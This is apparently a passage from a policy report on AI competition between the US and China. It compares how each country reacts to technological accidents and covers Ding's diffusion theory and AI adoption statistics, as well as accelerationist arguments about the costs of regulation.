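Americans angry at a technology can sue, campaign, vote and donate to politicians who agree with them. In China all of this is difficult or impossible. In 2008, milk powder contaminated with melamine, an industrial chemical, killed six babies and made about 300,000 ill. Chinese courts turned away many of the parents' suits, and in 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Zhao Lianhai, a father who had organized other parents, to two and a half years in prison.

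Censors can also keep an accident from becoming a national story, and an event few people hear about can't push a problem onto the political agenda. Even if an accident becomes well known, China has no opposition party to campaign on it. Coal and oil interests used election donations and newspapers to turn Chernobyl against nuclear power, and reactor growth slowed much less outside the democracies. Chinese people also trust AI more than Americans do.

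Consumers are harder to control than voters. After the milk scandal, Chinese parents bought foreign formula for years, in such quantities that Hong Kong limited departing travelers to two cans each in 2013. AI users in China would have less choice because the leading American companies don't offer their models there. People who lost trust in one Chinese chatbot would mostly switch to another.

### Why the same features could make a disaster worse

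Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then both at CNAS, argue in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023) that censorship and weak accountability make accidents more likely. When the state hides a disaster, citizens cannot demand change, companies face few consequences and the next company takes the same risks. Drexel and Kelley call this "disaster amnesia". It also helps explain Chinese optimism about technology, because people rarely hear about the failures. They quote the investor Kai-Fu Lee on China's tolerance for AI risks that would "scare away risk-sensitive American politicians".

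Censorship also makes emergencies worse. Local officials who report bad news risk their careers, so they suppress it until it's too big to hide. In the 1990s at least a million Chinese people caught HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions, while local officials hid the evidence. China's government concealed the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months. By the time the government acknowledged in January 2020 that COVID-19 spread between people, seven million people had left Wuhan. Kelley says in Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI* that whistleblowers have essentially no protection in China.

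CNAS (2024) went further and judged that AI catastrophes were especially likely to originate in China. That is in tension with the warning CNAS published a year later about an American Chernobyl. If a disaster is more likely in China, AI development is also more likely to stop there, unless the party can continue it despite the disaster. Drexel and Kelley partly accept that it can. They expect little public reaction in China and worry about the accident itself.

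Their best evidence comes from epidemics, which develop over weeks while local officials hold most of the information. An AI accident could develop faster and in public. American companies also miss bad news, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in, or hide it, as Cruise did after its accident. But American journalists, courts and regulators eventually exposed much of the story, which happens less often in China.

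The way Chinese experts discuss AI safety has also shifted significantly over two years, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024). China has since set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose members include the former diplomat Fu Ying and the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Andrew Yao. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), it is a coalition that advises the government and represents China abroad. It is not a regulator, and its exact relationship with the government is unclear.

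### Trains, reactors, chemical plants and embryos

If China were fully insulated, accidents and protests would rarely stop anything. The table shows four cases from before the current AI boom.

| Event | What the authorities halted | For how long | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protests against a chemical plant in Xiamen, 2007 | The plant | Permanently | Its owners built it in neighboring Zhangzhou |
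| Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, March 2011 | Approval of new reactors | 19 months | Reactors on the coast, but none inland |
| Train collision near Wenzhou, July 2011 | New railway projects and the fastest services | Projects until 2012, top speeds until 2017 | Both |
| Birth of gene-edited babies, November 2018 | Use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy | Still banned | Other gene-editing research never stopped |

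At Wenzhou, a high-speed train ran into another that had stopped on a viaduct, killing 40 people. Lightning had damaged the signaling equipment, and a design fault made the track ahead appear clear. Workers buried part of the wreckage within about a day. Propaganda officials told newspapers not to investigate, but millions of people discussed the crash on the microblogging site Weibo, and Premier Wen Jiabao promised an open inquiry. The inquiry found 54 officials at fault. Railway investment fell by about 30 percent in 2011 and did not get close to its old level until 2014, although the railway ministry's debts and a corruption case against its former minister also contributed.

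Drexel and Kelley write that the official response to Wenzhou had little effect on public safety. This looks wrong for high-speed rail. The network has grown from under 7,000 kilometers to more than 50,000 and has had no accident nearly as deadly since. Their claim holds up better for industry in general. In 2015 a chemical warehouse exploded in the port of Tianjin and killed 173 people.

The Fukushima freeze is harder to reconcile with the idea that China's political system insulates its industries from a backlash, because the accident happened in another country and harmed nobody in China. The government suspended approvals for new nuclear plants five days after the earthquake. American regulators licensed two new reactors in Georgia in February 2012, while the Chinese freeze was still in force. Chinese officials had talked of 70 gigawatts or more of nuclear capacity by 2020, but the country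 reached only about 50. Trouble with new reactor designs caused part of that shortfall.

The government had also prepared inland sites in Hunan, Hubei and Jiangxi provinces, but by the end of 2025 it had not approved a reactor at any of them. Some of the opposition came from other officials, including those of Wangjiang county, across the Yangtze River from the Jiangxi site, who publicly asked for the project to stop. The coast had room for more plants, so the government could give in to the inland opposition and still approve at least ten reactors a year from 2022 to 2025.

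Protesters can win in China when their demand is local. After residents of Xiamen spread warnings by text message about a planned plant for paraxylene, a raw material for polyester, thousands marched and the city gave up the project. Crowds in Dalian and Ningbo won similar promises in 2011 and 2012, though the Dalian plant was reportedly running again within months. Local leaders' careers depend partly on keeping order, so they have a reason to concede quickly. Despite these concessions, China's paraxylene capacity more than tripled in the following decade. The plant that Xiamen rejected was built in Zhangzhou instead, where it had a large explosion in 2015.

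In the case of the gene-edited babies, the pressure came from abroad. The scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos edited to resist HIV. Drexel and Kelley report that he at first received praise in China, and that the government changed its position after an international outcry. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime.

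### Driver assistance and robotaxis

On March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on a highway in Anhui province and caught fire, killing three students. The car had been traveling at 116 kilometers per hour in an assisted-driving mode until the driver took over seconds before the crash. Within three weeks, the industry ministry called in carmakers and restricted how they could advertise and update such systems.

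Binding rules took much longer. A mandatory standard for driver assistance takes effect in January 2027, 21 months after the crash. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that it covers data recording and driver training, among other things. Rules for more automated vehicles follow in July 2027. Manufacturers will have to show that their systems are as safe as human drivers and include an override, according to The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

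None of this interrupted sales. By 2026, 70 percent of new passenger cars in China had driver assistance. Three months after the crash, Xiaomi took about 289,000 orders in an hour for its next model.

Officials treated robotaxis more severely, though robotaxis had done less harm. In 2024, people in Wuhan protested against Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, because they feared that taxi drivers would lose their jobs. Regulators then stopped issuing permits for several months to calm the public, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. At the end of December 2024, while that freeze was in place or just ending, Wuhan and Beijing adopted regulations to support the industry, according to Caixin's *China Clears More Obstacles for Robotaxis* (2025).

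On March 31, 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped in Wuhan's traffic, stranding passengers, some on elevated roads. Police reported no injuries, according to the AI Incident Database. Baidu had to suspend its service in Wuhan, and in April regulators again stopped issuing permits nationwide, so companies could not enlarge their fleets, start new tests or enter new cities. Baidu's rivals Pony.ai and WeRide still added hundreds of cars that spring, possibly under permits they already held, according to Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026). TechNode's *Baidu's Apollo Go begins Swiss road tests With PostBus autonomous service* (2026) reports that Baidu began road tests in Switzerland in June.

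China resumed issuing robotaxi permits in July, about three months after the freeze began. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports that one of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen, which had lowered its barriers to entry. By then, Baidu's cars were back on Wuhan's streets, some with safety drivers.

California suspended only Cruise after its 2023 accident and let Waymo keep operating. China stopped new permits for every company because of a fault at Baidu, but for a much shorter time than Cruise was off the road. Neither Baidu nor the government has disclosed what went wrong, which is the kind of silence Drexel and Kelley warn about. Other robotaxi companies can't check their own cars for the same fault unless regulators have told them privately what it was.

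Chinese officials also respond to anxiety about jobs outside the taxi trade. Pak (2026) reports in *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* that workers remain vulnerable because top leaders are pushing companies to adopt AI in a sluggish economy. If the court rulings make it costly to replace staff with AI, companies will have less reason to adopt it, and AI will spread a little more slowly in China even without a vote or a disaster.

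### Limits on minors and on AI companions

China has restricted children's use of technology more tightly than any American state. In 2021 it limited minors' online gaming to 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, or three hours in most weeks (Huang 2021, *China goes where few parents dare to tread*).

China's rules on human-like AI, which took effect on July 15, 2026, forbid companies from offering minors virtual partners or relatives. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use these services, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Platforms must verify ages and provide a restricted mode for minors, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. They must also detect emotional distress in both adults and minors, and may not encourage dependence in either group.

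Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) gives the official reasons for China's ban on AI companions for minors, including a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20 percent said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people. American senators have proposed a similar ban in the GUARD Act. China's ban came into force less than seven months after the regulator published a draft.

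Companies went further than the rules required. The ban on virtual partners covers only minors, but ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew their main chatbots' companion features for adults too on the day the rules took effect, and Tencent had done so two weeks earlier, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). Many users moved to other apps, including one of ByteDance's own. Like the American chatbot laws, the rules hurt one kind of product but did not affect the training of the strongest models.

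### Setbacks that the government imposed itself

The Chinese technology industry's worst recent shock was a regulatory crackdown that did not follow an accident. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, publicly criticized financial regulators. On November 3 they stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before it was due to raise at least $34 billion in what would have been the largest such sale in history. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market power.

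The crackdown then spread. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York, the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove its app, citing data security. The app returned 18 months later. Also in July 2021, the government banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects, which quickly destroyed most of a large industry. The tutoring company New Oriental dismissed about 60,000 people. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value.

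Public feeling played some part, since parents resented the cost of tutoring, and drivers and delivery workers resented the platforms. But officials chose the targets and the timing, and companies had no realistic way to resist in court or in a legislature. The World Economic Forum's *What are the new video gaming restrictions for young people in China?* (2021) places the gaming limit in the same campaign. Regulators also stopped licensing new games for about eight months, as they had for nine months in 2018. They approved 679 games in 2021, down from 1,308 the year before, according to RADII's *Industry Insider Recounts Impact of China's Now-lifted Video Game Freeze*. Licensing resumed in April 2022, but yearly approvals did not return to the 2020 level until about 2024.

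It's hard to tell how much the crackdown delayed Chinese AI. Alibaba and Tencent, two of the country's main investors in AI, were cutting staff in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. But American limits on chip exports began that October and would have slowed Chinese AI companies anyway. The government was steering money toward chips and AI while it punished consumer internet companies, so the crackdown may have moved some engineers and capital into AI.

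Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until August 31, after Chinese regulators had written rules for generative AI and approved the product. The regulators were mainly concerned about what a chatbot might say about politics. A model that helped people organize protests could therefore provoke a harsher response in China than one that caused a fatal accident. American AI companies face little risk of that kind, though the Fable shutdown shows that officials in Washington can also stop a product overnight.

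### How quickly does China recover?

China is not insulated from backlash. Its officials react to accidents, protests, foreign criticism and their own fears, often faster and more broadly than American legislators. How long a halt lasts depends largely on how much the leadership needs the technology. Robotaxi permits resumed after about three months and reactor approvals after 19 months. Tutoring companies and inland reactors, which the government could do without, never recovered.

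AI is one of the technologies that China's leadership needs. If a Chinese AI company had a serious accident, the government would probably halt new releases across the industry, conduct a safety review and then allow a managed restart, perhaps within a year. Even a three-month halt would lengthen the American lead of six to eight months by almost half.

After an American disaster, Chinese officials might also pause to check their own industry, as they did after Fukushima. They would have good reason to if Chinese models had learned from the American one that failed. But in 2011 no rival was about to overtake China in reactors, and China lost little beyond electricity by pausing. In AI, officials would see a chance to gain on the United States. Bloomberg interpreted the return of robotaxi permits as a sign that competition with the United States was a priority again.

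Suppressed anger can return later. In *When Power Becomes a Liability*, Lovering describes how the Philippines mothballed its only nuclear plant two months after the dictator Ferdinand Marcos fell in 1986. In Taiwan, which built its reactors under authoritarian rule, opposition to nuclear power became part of the democracy movement, and the last reactor closed in 2025. Both countries abandoned nuclear power only after a change of regime, and Taiwan took decades longer to do so, which is too slow to matter to an AI lead measured in months.

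The difference between the two countries that most supports the argument is how restrictions end. Chinese regulators can lift a freeze as quickly as they imposed it, without explaining why. American agencies can do that too, as the Commerce Department did with Fable, but a statute passed after a disaster stays in force until Congress changes it, which Congress seldom does. An American reaction would probably begin later than a Chinese one and cover fewer companies, but if it became law it could last for decades.

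## Does public trust decide how widely a country uses AI?

American AI could lose ground without a disaster, a new law or a government order if people and firms declined to use it. How much this would matter depends on whether national power comes from having the best technology or from using it most widely. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that it comes from wide use.

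### Ding's theory

Ding thinks the country that gains most from a *general-purpose technology*, such as electricity or the computer, is the one whose firms learn to use it fastest. Many scholars had held instead that countries rise by dominating new industries, because the first country to make an important invention earns unusual profits from it and its rivals struggle to catch up. But general-purpose technologies keep improving for decades and have uses in nearly every industry, and firms must reorganize their work before they get much out of them. The gains therefore arrive late and come from thousands of ordinary firms. According to Ding, how fast firms learn to use the technology depends mainly on training enough ordinary engineers and agreeing on common standards, and less on having the most brilliant scientists.

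One of the book's cases is the period from 1870 to 1914, when the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Germany was ahead in the new science-based industries, and its firms came to make more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes. American firms instead spread the use of machine tools, which cut metal so precisely that a part would fit any copy of a product. The method moved from guns to sewing machines, bicycles and cars. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and engineering societies standardized features such as screw threads. Ding credits this broad application for America's rise.

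Other changes may explain much of the same rise. The economic historian Stephen Broadberry (1998) found that the United States overtook Britain in output per worker mainly by moving people out of farming and by becoming more productive in services. American factory workers were already about twice as productive as British ones around 1870, and the ratio changed little before 1914.

AI may also differ from earlier general-purpose technologies. Electric motors did little to speed up the invention of better motors, but AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones. If this speeds up progress enough, a lead of several months in the best models could grow into a much longer one before most firms had reorganized to use AI. McGuire's expectation that the better model will be decisive in war is a similar objection to Ding's theory, which is probably a better guide to decades of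 economic growth than to a short contest over the most dangerous abilities.

If Ding is right, distrust alone could end US leadership in AI by keeping Americans from using it, even if American companies kept building the best models. In Defense One's *Declining public trust in AI is a national-security problem* (June 2025), Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's work with the government, worried that China's higher trust in AI would lead to wider use, then faster growth and a better quality of life. OpenAI sells AI, so it would benefit if officials treated low adoption as a security problem.

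### How widely each country uses AI

The most cited international figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the quarter. Microsoft bases the estimate on anonymous data from its own software, adjusted for each country's internet access and mix of devices. The United States ranked 21st, with 31.3 percent. The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1 percent, Norway, Ireland and France were close to 48 percent, and Britain was at 42.2 percent.

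By the second quarter the American share had risen to 33.0 percent, but the country still ranked 21st, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026). Britain had already reached 36.4 percent in the first half of 2025. On this measure the United States is more than a year behind Britain, although it is well ahead of every other country in building models.

Microsoft's figure for China is 16.4 percent, or roughly 160 million people. The official Chinese count is more than four times as high. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports that the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body, put the number of users above 700 million at the end of June 2026, more than half the population. CNNIC apparently calculates its percentages from the whole population, including small children, since Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125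 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) reports 602 million users, or 42.8 percent, for December 2025.

Microsoft almost certainly undercounts China. Chinese people mostly use Chinese apps, often on phones, and Microsoft's data has limited coverage in parts of the country, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Microsoft's share for China rose by one percentage point between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, while CNNIC's count more than doubled during 2025. CNNIC's official count may be too high. Xinhua does not say how recently or how often someone had to use AI to count as a user, and officials have reason to want a high count.

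| Measure | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| People aged 15 to 64 who used generative AI in the quarter, estimated from device data | January–March 2026 | 31.3% | 16.4% |
| Adults who say they use chatbots | February 2026 | 49% | No figure |
| Users as a share of the whole population, official count | June 2026 | No figure | Over 50% |
| Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | Late 2026 | 25.0% | No figure |
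| Larger manufacturers that apply AI | June 2026 | No figure | Over 30% |

Pew's 49 percent and CNNIC's figure suggest that Americans and Chinese use AI about equally widely, so the 55-point gap in trust that Edelman measured has not produced a comparable gap in use.

The main figures on AI use by American businesses come from the Census Bureau, which asks a sample of firms every two weeks whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the latest result as 25.0 percent, with computing and publishing firms above 60 percent. Larger firms use AI more. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) gives an average of 40.7 percent for firms with at least 250 employees over six surveys ending in early October.

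The trend is harder to interpret than the level. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms only whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and about 12 percent of the largest firms said yes that September. The bureau then broadened the question, which accounts for much of the jump since. In October 2026, an executive order made the bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question, which could again make the results harder to compare over time.

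Other sources give much higher numbers. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp in which more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September, though Ramp's customers are probably not typical. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, reports that 69 percent of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia said their firms used AI.

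Most of this use is shallow. Executives in that survey averaged 1.5 hours a week with AI, and nine in ten saw no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over three years. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, based on the Census Bureau's survey, finds that 57 percent of the firms using AI do so in three or fewer business functions. Ding's theory concerns the reorganization of work across an economy. Microsoft's ranking doesn't measure that, because it counts a person who once asked a chatbot for a recipe the same as an engineer who uses AI all day. Nearly half of Norway's people use AI, but that alone is unlikely to make it a great power.

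China's strength may lie in using AI in factories. Zheng (2026) reports on the website of China's national radio that CNNIC found more than 30 percent of larger manufacturers applied AI. The American survey covers firms of every size, so the two numbers are not comparable. Chan (2026) told a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Chinese policymakers treat AI as a general-purpose technology and are directing it into manufacturing, health care and public services. Before the current boom, Ding argued in a 2023 article that China was much worse at spreading new technology through its economy than at inventing it, so observers overrated its power.

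### Does trust explain the differences?

The most direct claim that public trust decides how widely a country uses AI comes from *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026), published by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Klaassen and McDonald cite Ding for the view that a country gains more from deploying AI widely than from small improvements in models. They argue that wide deployment needs public trust, and that China may be years ahead on both. They therefore say progress depends on safety, and call for independent testing, open rules and support for workers who lose their jobs. This is a stronger case for caution than CNAS's because it would hold even if no disaster happened.

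Their examples of Chinese deployment are weak evidence about trust. They point to 18 fully automated port terminals and to more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. China has about 105 million manufacturing workers and a government that has subsidized automation for decades, which would explain the robots regardless of public opinion about AI. They also cite Agent Hospital, a Tsinghua University project in which AI doctors reached 93 percent accuracy. In the 2024 study, the patients were also AI programs, and the 93 percent was a score on medical exam questions.

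Worldwide, AI use is not higher where trust is higher. Klaassen and McDonald acknowledge that trust in AI is highest in low-income countries, but Microsoft finds that 27.5 percent of working-age people use AI in the richer Global North, compared with 15.4 percent in the Global South. Electricity, internet access and digital skills are scarcer in the South and probably explain most of that gap. Comparing rich countries with each other is a fairer test.

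Rich countries whose people are as wary of AI as Americans often use it more than the US does. The Dutch were less likely than Americans to tell Ipsos that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, yet 42.1 percent of them use it. Australians are about as worried as Americans in Pew's survey, and 39.5 percent of them use AI. Britain and Germany have similar levels of trust in Edelman's survey, but use is 11 percentage points higher in Britain. In late 2021, the French were the least favorable to AI of the 28 publics Ipsos surveyed. France now ranks fourth in the world for AI use, at 49.6 percent (Rakt, 2026, *La France vient de progresser sur le classement mondial de l'IA*).

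South Korea, where few people are mainly worried about AI, had the largest rise in AI use of any country in early 2026, from 30.7 to 37.1 percent. This is not clear support for Klaassen and McDonald, because Microsoft attributes the rise to models that had become much better at Korean, and Koreans were already relaxed about AI when fewer of them used it.

In the United States, the people most critical of AI include some of its heaviest users. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* describes college students as both leading adopters of AI and among the most vocal about its risks. Software developers are a clearer example. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84 percent used or planned to use AI tools, but more distrusted the tools' accuracy (46 percent) than trusted it (33 percent).

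Experiments provide better evidence that trust affects use. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) had people make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and let them bet on a statistical model or on a human. People who had seen the model make forecasts, and so make mistakes, were less willing to bet on it, even though it did better than the human. In later experiments, people used an imperfect model much more readily if they could adjust its answers slightly.

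Use could also influence trust. *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* (Culbreth, 2026) argues that Americans see AI's costs much more clearly than its benefits, and that the government should put AI into everyday services such as tax filing to show them the benefits. But this may not raise trust much, because familiarity has not made the students and developers less critical.

### What else holds AI back

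Trust may depend on reliability. Artificial Analysis tests models on hard factual questions and measures how often, when they don't answer correctly, they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In November 2026 the rate was 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A few weeks earlier it was 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. A model that answered 60 of 100 questions correctly would give about 24 wrong answers at Astra's rate and one or two at Argon's. A hospital or law firm that won't rely on a model that guesses so often may say it doesn't trust AI, but its complaint is about the product. All four models are American, so a dissatisfied customer can find one that guesses less often without turning to China.

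Errors matter less where people can catch them easily. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, which may be why developers use tools they distrust. By contrast, a lawyer has to look up every case a model cites. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organizational change than on the models' abilities.

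The economic historian Paul David (1990) showed that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove American factory machines around 1900, nearly two decades after the first central power stations, and did not supply about half until 1920. Owners had to redesign their factories around many small motors before electricity paid off. Firms that use AI in two or three functions and see no productivity gain look much like factories that replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else.

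Skills and infrastructure also differ between countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes the leading countries' success to early investment in digital infrastructure, AI training and government use of AI. Inside the United States, AI use averages 32.9 percent in metropolitan counties and 16.2 percent in rural ones, though the gap could reflect the kinds of jobs available as much as skills. Ding's explanation is also about skills, so the theory doesn't fit well as support for Klaassen and McDonald's claim about trust.

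For some American firms, savings seem to outweigh any distrust of AI or China. Chan notes that a growing number of Silicon Valley startups build on free Chinese models, and that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive called fast, capable and inexpensive.

The Census Bureau also asks firms why they don't use AI. When its researchers first analyzed the answers in 2024, the most common reason was that AI did not apply to the business. Models have improved a lot since then, and a manager who dislikes AI may be quick to decide that it doesn't apply. Still, a firm that sees no use for AI is more likely to be persuaded by a good example than by reassurance.

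The evidence suggests that general distrust only slightly reduces how many Americans use AI. Distrust matters more where a small group can block a change, as with reactors and robotaxis. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts went on strike in October 2024, partly over automation, and the contract they won keeps a ban on fully automated terminals. Fear for their jobs was reason enough to oppose automation, even if they believed the machines worked. Residents who vote down a data center have the same kind of power, as do hospital boards, insurers and teachers' unions.

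These gatekeepers are also the people most likely to change their minds after a disaster. If an AI agent corrupted the records of a large hospital chain, office workers would probably keep using chatbots, but other hospital boards would ask for proof that their own systems could not do the same. Independent tests of how often a model fails would help provide that evidence. Klaassen and McDonald may therefore have chosen a good remedy even though they overstate the role of public trust, since a hospital board needs evidence about the product whatever the public thinks of AI.

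## Is regulation a greater threat to American AI than disaster?

A hospital board might welcome independent tests of AI, but tests cost money and take time. Accelerationists argue that requiring such tests across a whole industry would hurt American AI more than the disasters that worry CNAS. Their main claims are that rules slow companies now while a disaster may never happen, that warnings about disaster cause the backlash, that safety rules protect the biggest companies, and that regulation rather than accidents ruined nuclear power.

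### What accelerationists say

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, gave the best-known version of the case in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He claimed that "the single greatest risk of AI" is China achieving global dominance instead of the West, as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Later that year, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because better AI could prevent deaths from disease and car crashes.

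Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) argues that governments should let people try new technologies by default and deal with harms as they appear. Thierer thinks a country that bases its policy on worst-case scenarios will miss many of the best outcomes.

Vice President JD Vance made this argument at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He said countries would win by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety".

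President Trump made the same case in September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he blamed "negative forces" for warning of things that would not happen, and said "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some regulation was necessary but didn't say what. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that he wrote days later that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers pleased only China. Before meeting Xi Jinping that month, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

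China's public reaction does not fit Trump's post very well. Its foreign ministry criticized Amodei's rhetoric as fear-mongering, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. But Amodei had said that any slowdown should preserve the American lead, which Beijing had obvious reasons to dislike. Beijing might still be glad to see American towns reject data centers.

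The accelerationist case depends heavily on the American lead being small. A rule that delayed every new model by three months would erase nearly half of a six-to-eight-month lead, and Congress seldom repeals rules that prove unnecessary.

### What existing rules cost

David Sacks, who was the White House AI adviser until March 2026, complained in January 2025 that President Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". The order, which Trump had just revoked, mainly required developers to report safety tests of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOPs), a measure of computation. No known model was that large when Biden signed the order in 2023. The order gave the government no power to block a release, and it is hard to find any delay that it caused.

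State legislation drew similar warnings. Transformer reported that a website funded by Andreessen's firm told Californians in 2024 that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Newsom vetoed the bill and a year later signed the milder SB 53. Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, while SB 53 was in force.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute asked several AI models in 2025 to estimate how much work various AI bills would require. For an early version of New York's RAISE Act, the estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, roughly the work of one full-time employee. At $250 an hour, the higher estimate comes to about $700,000. The law applies to companies with revenue above $500 million.

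Such estimates can be far too low. The Sarbanes-Oxley rule on financial controls cost large companies more than 40 times what regulators had expected an average company to pay. If the estimate for the RAISE Act were too low by the same factor, the first year would cost about $30 million. That would be 6 percent of revenue for the smallest company under the law and a trivial sum for Anthropic, which earned $17 billion in one quarter.

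Broader laws cost more. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the think tank CEPS, estimated that the planned AI Act would add about 17 percent to the cost of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of European technology rules, used this figure to estimate a loss of €31 billion over five years. CEPS researchers replied that the calculation had applied the 17 percent to all AI, although the Commission expected only 5 to 15 percent of systems to be high-risk. At those shares, the average cost increase across all AI would be 1 to 3 percent.

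The strongest evidence that rules hurt investment comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's privacy law, which took effect in 2018. In Paris, Vance mentioned its burden on small firms. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman (2021) found that venture capital deals for young European technology companies fell by about a quarter relative to deals for American ones. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect and that launches of new apps fell by half. The law may have removed some apps that abused people's data, but a loss on that scale probably included useful products too.

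The GDPR covers nearly every company that handles personal data, so its effects are a better guide to those of a sweeping AI law than to those of rules for a few frontier developers. It also can't explain all of Europe's weakness in AI. American venture investment was already several times Europe's before the GDPR took effect in 2018. Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the European Union but has no general AI law, and Stanford HAI's figures still put American private investment in AI at about five times Britain's per person in 2024. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness blamed scarce venture capital and a market split among 27 countries as well as regulation.

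Rules can also help a technology spread. The newsletter Navigating AI Risks gives the example of credit cards. When Congress limited cardholders' liability for fraud in the 1970s, people trusted cards more. The payment networks, which now bore the losses, developed some of the first commercial neural networks to detect fraud.

So accelerationists overstate the burden of the rules the United States has adopted, which mostly require companies to publish and report. They have a much better case against stronger rules. The waiting period that Amodei proposed in November 2026 could delay a company by several months a year, and China would not have to observe it. But no country has tried such a rule, so a forecast of that delay is no more certain than a forecast of a disaster.

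### Dealing with harm afterward

Accelerationists plan to deal with harms after they occur. In a 2021 interview, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked why the country shouldn't "wait until something bad happens" and then work out how to regulate AI. Navigating AI Risks quotes the remark as an example of using China as a reason not to regulate. Waiting is reasonable if the first serious harm is small and legislators respond calmly, but if the harm is large, waiting leads to the panicked regulation that CNAS fears.

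Sacks prefers lawsuits to an approval process. In September 2026 he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could slow down whenever they liked, but should not ask for an approval process to replace product liability, or for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that Europe has also chosen liability. From December 9, 2026, European law treats standalone software as a product, so its maker must pay for harm caused by defects even if the maker was not careless.

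The threat of lawsuits gives a company a reason to be careful and lets it decide how, and the chatbot suits show that this can work quickly. But a company can pay only what it has, which would not cover the damage from an engineered pandemic, so beyond a certain point a worse disaster would cost it nothing more. Voluntary restraint has a different weakness, since a company's rivals don't have to do the same. For example, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks.

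### Do warnings cause the backlash?

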